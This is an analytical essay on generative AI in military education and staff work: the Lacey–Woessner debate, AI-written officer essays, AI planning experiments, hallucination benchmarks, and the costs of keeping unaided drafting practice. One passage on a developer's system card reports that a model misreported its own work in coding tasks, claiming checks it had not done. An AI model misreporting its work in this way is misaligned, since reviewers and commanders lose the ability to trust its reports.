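James Lacey, who holds a chair in war studies at Marine Corps University, goes furthest in favour of AI. In the 2024–25 academic year he let his students at the Marine Corps War College use it without limits. Lacey (2025), in *Peering into the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Classroom*, describes a team that produced a 6,000-word essay on the Philadelphia campaign of 1777 almost entirely with AI, using separate tools to find sources, outline the argument and write the sections. He concluded that schools cannot control AI use and should stop grading writing. He thought AI would do most of these officers' writing later in their careers anyway, and he regretted that a colleague spent up to 20 hours a week teaching students to write when they could have been studying war.

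Matthew Woessner objected that October, and Lacey replied in November with *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (2025), published in Small Wars Journal. Lacey wrote that every war college student is near or over 40, can already read and write, and has almost certainly spent a whole career without AI. He thought that making them prove they could do without it would waste their year.

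Lacey's argument that students have already lived without AI largely holds for the war colleges of 2025. A lieutenant colonel that year had spent well over a decade on work that no chatbot could have done for her. The argument will not hold for later students. A lieutenant commissioned in the spring of 2026 probably started university in the autumn when ChatGPT appeared, and she will be due for staff college in about 2036 and war college in the early 2040s. Even now, the argument does not cover cadets and lieutenants. *Warfare at the Speed of Thought*, an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute that favours adopting AI, places the danger to independent thinking in the years when future leaders' minds are still developing. Lacey nevertheless wants AI throughout military education, including for the cadets and lieutenants his best argument does not cover.

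Lacey also doubted that any student was unaware that AI systems make things up. Woessner (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education*, quotes that remark and insists that faculty must still keep the technology from replacing progress in reading, writing and critical thinking. Lacey's doubt is reasonable, but a reviewer who knows that models fabricate has reason to suspect the whole draft, without knowing that the sentence about the bridging company's march is the one to suspect.

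The Army's staff college has started to teach officers how AI tools work. Its 48-hour elective covers the mechanics of language models and has students build agents for real Army problems. According to EIN Presswire's *Beyond the basic rifleman*, 130 students took it, and nearly two thirds had little or no experience of using AI in an operational setting. Officers who understand that a model predicts likely words should find it easier to guess where it will go wrong, for example by merging two units' reports into one event. They still need military knowledge, such as how fast a bridging company moves. They could instead have spent the 48 hours writing twelve estimates by hand, at four hours each.

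### How officers should get the knowledge

Lacey and Woessner agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. In his Small Wars Journal article, Lacey defines critical thinking as questioning assumptions, and says it requires a large body of knowledge to test them against. He says officers build that knowledge through intense reading, study and active methods such as wargames. This is close to the first premise of the four-step argument, but he disputes Woessner's view of how officers should acquire that knowledge.

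Under Lacey's plan, AI systems would teach the basics of every course for two hours a day, several days a week, and test students regularly. Students would have to show basic proficiency before moving on. Lessons would end by ten in the morning, leaving the rest of the day for military history, planning exercises, wargames and research, with professors as coaches. In his own courses, Lacey had already planned a chatbot for each topic, loaded with published work he had selected, along with study guides and audio discussions of the readings. He assigned whole books instead of chapters and cut the number of topics to make room for them.

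The plan is strongest in its diagnosis of the ordinary seminar. Lacey says that military schools often talk about the Socratic method but almost never use it, because students usually know only what they read the night before. A tutor that taught them the facts first would let the professor spend the day on reasoning. An officer who had learned march speeds and bridge lengths by ten in the morning could spend the afternoon estimating river crossings, an exercise few schools now have time for.

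Lacey offers two pieces of evidence that it would work. One is the Alpha School in Austin, Texas, where children learn from an AI platform for two hours a day and, he reports, score in the top 0.1 per cent of schools nationally. He calls the results astonishing even after allowing for the families' wealth, but does not compare the children with similar ones elsewhere. The example also comes from a grade school, although Lacey had just told Woessner that professional military education "is not grade school".

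The other is the Harvard physics trial, which Lacey describes inaccurately. He writes that students with an AI tutor learned the material in half the time and retained twice as much in later testing. Kestin and colleagues did find a median gain more than twice as large, but the median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor against 60 in class, about a fifth less. The trial also tested students straight after the lessons, so it did not measure retention. Early scores can be a poor guide to retention, as the students who reread a passage fourteen times did best at first and worst a week later. In one respect Lacey undersells the result, because the students with the tutor outperformed a class that used the kind of active teaching he admires.

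Lacey says his chatbots can answer students' questions at any hour. Like the Harvard tutor, they have good material, but perhaps they do not withhold answers as it did. Withholding answers was the difference between the harmless chatbot and the harmful one in the Turkish school trial.

Lacey asked his students for a quick note on how they were using AI in their courses, and their accounts show both kinds of use. Almost all of them had AI turn the assigned readings into summaries or audio before class. One built an agent from the methods of great commanders and had it criticise his own answers to case studies, so he had to do his own reasoning first. The comments Lacey prints about critical thinking are nearly all positive, though one student warned against using AI as "the easy button". The students knew their professor was enthusiastic about AI, and people are poor judges of how much they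 have learned. Their comments are decent evidence that experienced officers like working this way, but weaker evidence of how much they learn from it.

Woessner, a dean at the National Defense University, thinks officers should learn the basics by doing them. When he taught statistics at Penn State, he made students work out regression results (the slope of a line through scattered data, and how well it fits) with a simple calculator and a sheet of equations before he let them use software. He found that the hand calculations showed them how the method worked and made them better users of the program. Similarly, he thinks he and Lacey can get so much out of AI only because each brings decades of knowledge to it.

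The comparison with regression suits estimates well, because a lieutenant who has divided distance by time for fifty columns would probably notice an impossible march in a model's draft. But it rests on one teacher's recollection, and regression has a correct answer that a student can check, which much staff work lacks. Research on worked examples also suggests that complete beginners should study good solutions before producing their own. An AI tutor could help a lieutenant in her first weeks by showing her sound estimates with the reasoning spelled out. Woessner's position allows for this, since he wants AI in the curriculum and objects only to students who use it in place of learning the basics.

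Lacey and Woessner differ more sharply over writing. In Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost*, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense proposes that officials decide deliberately which skills national security staff can do without, protecting critical thinking and leaving lesser skills to machines. Lacey would include writing among the skills to give up, but Woessner would not. He has the better case on estimates, because a lieutenant who tries to write a sentence about a bridge's length may find that she has no source for it, while a finished AI draft can hide that gap.

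### Essays that officers did not write

Lacey wrote in November that nobody was surrendering their judgment to AI. But two Army officers, Tim Devine, who teaches in the Army's schools, and Todd Graham, who had recently graduated from one, report in *Change or Just Cheating?* (2026) that officers increasingly hand in essays and even theses written by AI, despite rules against it. Several students admitted this when questioned, and some said they had spent more time fooling AI-detection software than composing their own thoughts.

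Devine and Graham concede that empirical evidence is limited because this kind of cheating is hard to prove. Instructors also notice only the clumsy cases, so nobody can tell from Devine and Graham's account how common the practice is. The most useful detail for the four-step argument is that the papers contained incorrect citations, factual errors and bizarre reasoning. The officers who submitted them had mostly learned to write before chatbots existed. They may have lacked the knowledge to spot the mistakes, but it is at least as likely that they never checked.

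Devine and Graham believe signed pledges do little to stop this. They draw on *Lying to Ourselves*, a 2015 study in which Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras argued that Army officers face so many demands, and must certify so often that they have met them, that signing dishonestly no longer troubles them. If that is right, a reviewer's signature under "sources verified" is also weak evidence that the reviewer checked them.

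Woessner proposes checkpoints during the year at which students work without AI: handwritten exams, multiple-choice tests, class discussions and, at the end, an oral examination before several professors. He has sat on such examination boards at the Army War College and has seen students fail, although most pass. Students who know the test is coming have a reason to do the reading. Yao's study of competitive programmers is consistent with this but does not prove it.

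Neither man dwells on how little judgment a student may need to pass an oral exam. The Army War College began giving chatbots mock versions of its oral exam in February 2026, and *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* reports that all four models passed without seeing the core course materials. Students can't consult a chatbot during the exam, so it still tests what they know, but if a model can pass on general knowledge, a pass may show less judgment than examiners assume. In a related example from Lacey, a student had AI study Lacey's online writings, predict his exam questions and draft short answers, and all four questions Lacey asked were on the list. The student certainly learned something, but the board may have heard him recite a model's reasoning.

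Examiners could avoid this by asking about material that nobody has seen. Devine and Graham suggest having students analyse a situation as it unfolds and present their findings immediately, or brief a senior leader in small groups. They would pair this with exercises that reward good use of AI, such as one they saw in which an agent helped students develop plans and then commented on how well the students had used it. They also want students to write essays inside a school program that records the process. An instructor could then see that a paragraph had appeared all at once, but not whether the student understood it.

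Lacey would instead ask for the list of prompts behind an essay, so that he could follow the student's thinking. Such a list shows what an officer asked, but it is less useful for showing what she failed to question, which is where a fabrication gets through. His plan to split each seminar into two groups of seven or eight is a better safeguard, because no student could hide and each would in effect be checked without AI every week. However, small groups take a lot of a professor's time, and by November he was promising that AI would let schools teach more students with fewer teachers. Both might be possible if AI saves professors as much preparation time as he says, but he does not work out the hours.

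Some people would also let AI grade student papers. Lacey reports that a model gave 30 old student papers the same grades as he had. This is weaker evidence if most of the papers had received the same grade, and he does not give the spread. Small Wars Journal's *AI-First Professional Military Education* (2026) calls for schools to use grading as a low-stakes trial of human–machine teams before the armed forces rely on them in combat. If a school let AI both draft and grade essays, there might be no human reading how a student reasons.

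Devine and Graham recommend practice both with AI and without it. They think Woessner's checkpoints undervalue skill with AI, but he says the checkpoints leave room for assignments that use it, so their disagreement with him is small. Unlike him, they recommend unaided practice because they expect enemies to jam the networks that AI tools depend on. Defense.info's *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* (2026) similarly recommends exercises in degraded conditions. Training for outages would give officers useful drafting practice. But an army that came to trust its networks might drop the exercises, and it would still need reviewers with that practice because AI fabrications reach commanders when the network is working.

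### Schools as laboratories

Benjamin Jensen, also of Marine Corps University, is less interested in how students write than in how their work could be used. He complains that commercial models contain more knowledge about celebrities than about the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. In *Building a New Brain*, Jensen (2025) wants war colleges to become small, demanding laboratories where students solve current operational problems. Schools would capture the best solutions and use them to refine the military's models through reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones.

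Jensen's proposal comes closest of these to the practice that lieutenants may lose. He wants students to generate estimates and analyse courses of action, and he expects some of them to fail. Officers would learn by doing the work, and the force would get models that reflected its doctrine.

Lacey likes much of this but asks where students would learn the core skills that such research requires, since a year on narrow problems leaves little time for broad knowledge. Devine and Graham object that small elite schools would leave the wider force unprepared. If students begin their solutions from AI drafts, the school will also feed a model's own output back to it, labelled as expert judgment. Nobody knows the right answer to a campaign that has not happened, so the model would learn what professors find convincing. Requiring students to write the first version unaided would reduce the reuse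 of model output and give them practice, so Jensen also has reason to want something like Woessner's checkpoints.

*AI Enters the Classroom at the Marine War College* (*Military.com*, November 2025) reported that the Marine Corps War College was already testing AI in staff planning, wargaming and decision exercises. These exercises resemble staff work much more than essays do, so it matters more whether the student or the AI writes the first draft. *The Next School of War* (Tracy and Jensen, 2026) describes wider changes at Marine Corps University, whose president is Brigadier General Matthew Tracy. Students spend more time in secure rooms on a classified curriculum that includes advanced wargaming and experiments with AI. This could improve their estimates of enemies, because most reporting on actual enemies is classified and a student cannot learn an enemy's habits from published essays.

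### The sergeant's questions

A lieutenant spends most of her first years in a unit, where her main teacher is the sergeant who reads her drafts. Suppose a draft mentions a bridging company, and he asks which report that came from. If she wrote the draft, she has to retrace her reasoning, and he can tell from her answer whether she misread a report or did not know that bridging companies travel separately. If a model wrote it, she may have no reasoning to retrace. He can still correct the sentence, but she will learn little from it, and he will have little idea what she misunderstood.

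A lieutenant may also stop bringing her sergeant questions, because she can ask a chatbot at any hour without being judged for it. Lacey counts this constant availability among AI's chief advantages, and it probably is one for learning facts about Napoleon. But a sergeant decides what to teach partly from what his lieutenants ask. With fewer questions, he would have less idea of what they don't know, even while their drafts were improving.

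In an essay on an Australian Army website, David Guthrie warns that Australia's forces could become an organisation of "validators rather than thinkers" as staff move from analysing problems to approving a machine's analysis. He focuses on the loss of what he calls productive struggle rather than on fabrications. He proposes treating intellectual rigour as force protection, the military term for measures that keep a force's own people safe. Commanders would train it deliberately and value the depth of an officer's reasoning above polish and speed. In a staff section, a sergeant would send back a clean draft if the lieutenant could not defend it. Guthrie argues from principle and from studies of civilians, and offers no measurements of Australian staffs.

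Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), brought the question to a wider audience in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2026. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) describes her essay as examining how AI could affect military decision-making and human judgment as the Pentagon builds it into operations and training. Training is a better place to look for these effects than the war colleges, because it reaches officers before they have developed much judgment.

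Research on how AI affects officers early in their careers has barely begun. *Integration Of Generative Artificial Intelligence In Military Training* (Martins, 2026) surveyed first-year cadets at the Portuguese Military Academy, but its questionnaire cannot measure what they can do without AI.

*AI in Military Education*, by Mie Augier and Jamie Porchia (Center for International Maritime Security, November 2026), comes closest to the concern about lieutenants. It applies the medical terms to military training. Augier and Porchia say never-skilling could happen when an armed force puts AI into initial training before people are competent enough without it. They use mis-skilling more loosely than the medical writers do, to describe someone who can operate a tool but barely understands its output. They take these risks from other professions and do not claim to have observed them in military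 units.

Their advice draws on their own teaching. They discuss cases of organisations adopting new technology, let students try different AI tools, and vary how much AI students may use. An instructor could turn this last practice into an experiment with almost no extra work by assigning the levels of AI use at random and then testing everyone without AI.

Their account of never-skilling and Woessner's checkpoints both depend on a standard of competence without AI, but nobody in the dispute says what that standard would be for writing an estimate. An instructor deciding when a new lieutenant could start using GenAI.mil would have to choose whether the lieutenant should first write ten estimates by hand or a hundred.

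## Keeping unaided practice: methods, costs and the case against

An instructor deciding whether to require ten handwritten estimates or a hundred would first have to answer colleagues who would require none. Models have improved quickly, and an army that spends the next decade teaching lieutenants to draft may find that by the late 2030s the models hardly ever fabricate. The four-step argument depends on there still being fabrications to catch, and if there are almost none, it matters little whether anyone has the knowledge to catch them.

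### AI plans against human plans in Las Vegas

Those colleagues could cite an experiment that a unit from Nellis Air Force Base ran in downtown Las Vegas in September 2025. AI tools and American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same battle problems, such as planning an airstrike, and produced courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid.

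That compares the best of several tools with the typical person, and Henley gives no scores for the other tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, added more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the written briefing so that its software could process them. The people had about 20 pages to read and worked with unfamiliar unclassified data, and Ohlund's team purposely set them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

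These caveats explain only part of the gap. Wars are unfamiliar and stressful too, and people in the experiment forgot or misremembered what they had read, errors the best tools did not make.

The errors in an earlier round are more useful for judging the objection. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the tools had written plans about 400 times faster than people, but that some would not have worked. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the mistakes were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather. The 97 per cent score came from a round that did not fully simulate weather, and people added its effects by hand, so the score is weak evidence that developers had fixed that kind of mistake. The Department of War described the earlier round more favourably, saying that the software was as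 accurate as people and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Both accounts may be right, because a subtle mistake can be quick to fix once somebody who understands sensors and weather has found it.

Ohlund also said his team saw no hallucinations. But the tools were planning for friendly aircraft whose fuel and weapons were listed in the briefing, while an intelligence estimate concerns an enemy who is trying to hide those figures.

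### What the Army War College found

The Army War College had a worse experience with Donovan, a planning system from the company Scale AI. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports on a week-long classified war game in May 2025. When planners needed movement times, Donovan guessed them from its data instead of calculating them. It could not reason reliably about distances on a map, and it did not retain earlier work unless someone managed its memory. One would expect such a system to produce errors like an invented march of 240 km in three hours. Donovan's performance did not improve because the contract paid for licences but not for improvements.

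Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe another game that July, in which a team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The team realised this half an hour into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

Some of this evidence is already out of date. In the July game, Donovan ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and newer models can do the arithmetic by writing and running a short program. Donovan's lack of a calculator is therefore a poor reason to make lieutenants draft by hand in 2036. People will probably still defer to newer models as the team did, though this does less harm if the plans are nearly always right.

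### How often current models are wrong

Nobody has published an error rate for military summaries, so the nearest evidence comes from general tests. One is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version of a test of factual recall. It gives each model a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68 per cent right and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly.

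Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a "hallucination rate" of 11 per cent. That rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model gave a wrong answer when it could have admitted ignorance. Together, the two figures imply that Carbon got roughly 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. A staff officer should probably prefer Carbon, since a gap in a draft is easier to see than an invented bridging company.

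These questions test what a model remembers. A model writing a summary has the reports in front of it and should do better. But a recall test doesn't measure how well a model copies a figure from a report or handles the harder task of deciding whether two reports describe the same unit.

Improvements in AI reliability support the case against unaided practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's newest model, makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. OpenAI warns that it chose hard cases and that the rates do not describe ordinary use. In coding tasks designed to tempt a model into dishonesty, Sol misreported its own work four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have checked something it had not. Such false claims matter to a reviewer who reads "all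 sources verified" under an AI draft.

### Do the usual replies hold up?

People who want to keep unaided practice often answer that rare errors are harder to notice. Laboratory evidence supports this, but it doesn't make their case on its own, because people can miss a larger share of rare errors and still miss fewer in total. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. In a thousand pictures, that is 35 missed tools in the first case and three in the second.

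The reply is stronger if the few remaining errors are worse than those that disappeared. Software can easily remove invented sources, so the faults left in later drafts may mostly be ones like a sensor that doesn't suit the weather. Commanders who have seen a hundred sound estimates may also stop holding anything in reserve against a bad one.

The second reply is that communications links fail in combat. A contributor to War on the Rocks warns that systems which work well in a connected exercise can become liabilities once a staff has lost the habit of planning without them. This is a good reason to practise unaided, but an army could also solve part of the problem by running a smaller model on a server in the headquarters. The same contributor describes a danger that better hardware would not remove. An enemy can set out decoys and fake signals, and even a model that never invents anything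 will include them in its summary. To doubt that summary, an officer needs to know how the enemy really behaves, which is the same knowledge that exposes fabrications.

Somebody must also decide when a model is good enough to trust, and developers' own figures are a poor basis for that decision. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes OpenAI's note that its published scores are "the maximum at any effort", so they may not reflect the effort setting a busy lieutenant uses. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Less than three weeks after publication, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the tests.

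An army could run its own test, but showing that errors are rare takes a lot of checking. If checkers find no fabrications in *n* estimates, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at the usual 95 per cent confidence). To show that fewer than one estimate in a thousand contains a fabrication, they would have to check 3,000 estimates and find none. Reworking each one from the evidence, at four hours apiece, would take 12,000 hours, or more than six people working for a year, and the army would have to repeat the test for each new model. The checkers must also be able to write an estimate unaided, just as someone in Las Vegas had to judge which plans were viable.

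This reply justifies keeping some experts but doesn't justify teaching every lieutenant to draft. A few dozen testers might be enough. However, armies promote from within and can't tell which lieutenants will make good testers, so they would have to train many more than they need.

Wilcox and Pfaff give a reason for unaided practice that holds even if the model makes no errors. They quote Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable", and credit an anonymous reviewer with the inference that planning loses some of its value when people are removed from it. An officer who worked out why the enemy could cross at only one site will adjust quickly when a second bridging company appears, while one who got the right answer from a model may have to ask it again. This seems to be the strongest reply to the objection, though nobody has measured how much better the first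 officer does.

### Four ways to keep people drafting

The simplest method is to write first and use the model afterwards. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before they show it to an AI. Their advice fits the finding that physicians reflect more when a system contradicts a view they already hold. If the lieutenant writes a whole estimate herself first, the army saves none of her drafting time. She could instead take ten minutes to write down her conclusion and main reasons before opening the AI draft. That would protect her judgment from the draft but give her little practice at putting together evidence from forty reports.

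Some instructors think novices gain from having AI available throughout. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) claims that AI led novice planners to apply doctrine more deeply in a November 2025 war game at the Army's staff college. This is plausible because a model can find the relevant paragraph of a manual in seconds. But the claim describes how students planned with the tool, and the more the tool helps, the further their output exceeds what they could do without it.

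Another method is to use the AI as a critic. The lieutenant writes the estimate, and the model looks for contradictions, unsupported claims and reports she overlooked. She still does the reasoning, and the model might catch the missing drone photograph. But the programmers who kept asking an assistant to check their code learned least, so she should probably get only one critique, at the end, and have to answer it herself. The model will also have blind spots. In a July 2025 exercise that Wilcox and Metcalf describe, students planning a response to a Chinese cyber-attack never mentioned Taiwan. The AI didn't either, because neither the scenario nor the students' papers had mentioned it.

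An office could also require people to write a set share of their products unaided. Wilcox and Metcalf suggest something similar, advising planners to stop and work without the machine whenever it erodes their grasp of the plan. But a planner who has lost that grasp is badly placed to notice, and a fixed share doesn't depend on noticing. People may still cheat, as many of Shen and Tamkin's participants did until the researchers recorded their screens, and a captain in a hurry will choose the least important products to write unaided. Drawing the products by lot would prevent the second problem and let the office compare AI-drafted work fairly with unaided work.

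Periodic unaided tests require the fewest resources of any method, and war colleges could hold them at the checkpoints Woessner proposes. Having officers write one estimate every six months would show who can still do it. Two estimates a year would do little to teach a lieutenant who can't, but her captain would learn that she needs more practice.

### Telling people how much they hand over

A fifth approach leaves people free to use AI as they like and tells them how they are using it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 704 British adults recruited online. Everyone practised ten fraction problems, seeing the correct solution after each, and then did six more without help. One group never had AI. The other four groups had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if asked.

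One of those four groups had only the assistant. In another, a model also wrote each person a short message after each problem, based on that person's chat record. The message described how the person had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice on later problems. A third group earned points based on how much help they took. A correct answer was worth 10 points with no AI or with guidance only, 5 after asking for an intermediate result, and 1 after asking for the complete answer. The last group had both the messages and the points.

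| Group | Problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues conclude that the feedback reduced offloading and improved unaided performance, and that the points did neither. The two groups that got feedback averaged about 66 per cent on the six-question test, compared with about 60 per cent for the two AI groups without it, a difference of about a third of a question.

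The evidence for that difference is weak. Maier and colleagues announced in advance that they would use one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Both results were significant under those tests but would have narrowly missed significance under the more common two-sided test. The feedback also brought people only to about the level of the group that had no AI. That group did not do significantly better than the people who had only the assistant, so there may have been little loss for the feedback to reverse.

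About as many people asked for at least one complete answer with feedback as without it (38 and 39 per cent). But after asking for one answer, people asked for the next in 56 per cent of cases with feedback and 70 per cent without, so the messages seem to have interrupted a habit. The points made people use the assistant less, but their test scores were no better, and they reported more mental effort than people who got the messages. An army that marked lieutenants down for using GenAI.mil might get the same result.

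A staff version would be easy to build. After each estimate, the portal could show a lieutenant how many of her last five conclusions she had written herself. It would be unwise to expect much from this alone, because in the study the test came minutes after the practice, most adults had already learned fractions at school, and the assistant withheld answers unless people asked for them. A drafting tool supplies answers by default.

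### Pilots, gunners and midshipmen

Aviation has already had to decide whether to preserve a skill that a machine had taken over. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a safety alert encouraging them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, for example when the workload was low. The FAA had found an increase in manual handling errors in flight data, and feared that constant use of the autopilot left pilots less able to recover an aircraft quickly. Airlines could ignore the alert. Three years later the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was in a poor position to know how often pilots flew by hand, so it could not have measured the benefit of hand flying either.

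The FAA's first advice concentrated on handling the aircraft, the skill that held up best in Casner's simulator study. In 2022 the agency issued longer guidance that also covered monitoring the flight path and managing the automation. An army could make the same mistake if its lieutenants practised the format of an estimate, which they will remember anyway, and neglected the questions behind it.

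Artillery officers have argued for years over manual gunnery. To aim a howitzer by hand, soldiers plot the gun and the target on a chart, measure the direction and range, look up the barrel elevation in printed tables, and correct for wind, air temperature and propellant temperature. A computer now does this in moments. Opponents of teaching the manual method say that it takes up hours students need for the system they will use, and that the best backup for a computer is a second computer. Supporters say that computers lose power, and that a lieutenant who has worked the problem by hand will notice when someone has typed in the wrong altitude.

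The Army has kept manual gunnery in its doctrine and published a full manual on it in 2016. The claim that learning it helps soldiers notice computer errors is the closest parallel in any of these cases to the worry about AI drafts, and it would be easy to test. An instructor could give computer solutions with planted mistakes to two classes, only one of which had learned manual gunnery, and count how many mistakes each class caught. There seems to be no published trial of this kind, so the artillery has been arguing from experience, much as Lacey and Woessner do.

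The US Naval Academy dropped its required training in celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation had made it seem obsolete. It brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy might jam the satellites or attack the Navy's computers, and the ship would then have no other way to fix its position far from land. The few hours of lessons take little time for a useful backup, but they may not be enough for a midshipman to still have the skill ten years later, and the academy does not appear to have published any test of this.

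The Navy's decision is the easiest to defend because a navigator usually knows when the satellite signal is lost and can switch to a sextant. A reviewer gets no such warning when a draft contains a fabrication, so she cannot save her skill for emergencies.

### What one product in five would cost

None of these institutions has published how much time its practice takes per person, but a staff section can work out its own figure. Suppose a section has ten analysts, who each work 40 hours and write five estimates a week. An estimate takes four hours unaided, or an hour and a half with an AI draft, including checking. Each analyst writes one of the five unaided, and a sergeant spends half an hour correcting it with her.

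Each unaided estimate takes two and a half hours longer than an AI-drafted one, so the ten analysts lose 25 hours a week. The sergeant's corrections add another five. The total is 30 hours, or 7.5 per cent of the analysts' 400. Over a 46-week working year, that comes to 1,380 hours, about three quarters of one analyst's time. Using AI for everything would have saved the section 125 hours a week compared with writing everything by hand, so the rule reduces that saving by about a quarter.

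| What changes | Hours a week | Share of 400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 7.5% |
| An AI-drafted estimate takes only 48 minutes | 37 | 9.3% |
| An unaided estimate takes six hours | 50 | 12.5% |
| Only the four most junior analysts follow the rule | 12 | 3% |

The third row is realistic for beginners, who work slowly. The last row suggests a way to make the policy manageable, since juniors have the most to gain from unaided practice and senior analysts could keep their skill with an occasional test. At 46 unaided estimates a year, a junior would reach a hundred in a little over two years, which is within a normal first posting.

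The benefit of the section's 1,380 hours of practice is much less certain. The section produces 2,300 estimates a year, 1,840 of them from AI drafts. If one draft in 20 contains a serious fabrication, there are 92 to catch. If practice enables reviewers to catch ten more in every hundred, they stop about nine that would have got through, and each takes 150 hours of practice. Most commanders would accept that to avoid moving their reserve to the wrong site. If only one draft in 200 contains a serious fabrication, each extra catch takes 1,500 hours, and the case for the rule then has to rest on deception, adaptability and the need for people who can test the next model. The calculation also makes the policy look better than it is in one respect, because the army spends the hours now and gets most of the better reviewing ten years later, from those analysts who stay.

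### Fewer desks for beginners

The calculation assumes that the section still has ten analysts. The War on the Rocks article argues that AI should let headquarters shrink, with the deepest cuts among "the people who produce information" and the lightest among those with the expertise to challenge it. Small headquarters are easier to move and harder for an enemy to find, a serious advantage when drones are overhead. The article proposes starting with the running estimate.

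Most of the people who produce information are juniors. Suppose six of the ten analysts are junior, and a third of juniors usually stay long enough to become senior reviewers. Each group of juniors then supplies two future reviewers. If the section cuts four junior posts and no senior ones, it will review drafts as well as before, perhaps better, for several years. But each group will then supply fewer than one reviewer on average, and rules about unaided practice cannot help analysts the army never posted there.

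An army could keep some posts mainly for training, as hospitals do with residents, and accept that the people in them will produce less than a model would. These posts are harder to defend in a budget than three hours of practice a week for each analyst, because each post has a salary attached and a headquarters under pressure to shrink will see that software does the same work faster. The contributor proposes that the Pentagon designate one headquarters as a testbed for smaller staffs. The Pentagon could test junior officers unaided when they arrive and leave, both there and at a headquarters that had kept its old size.
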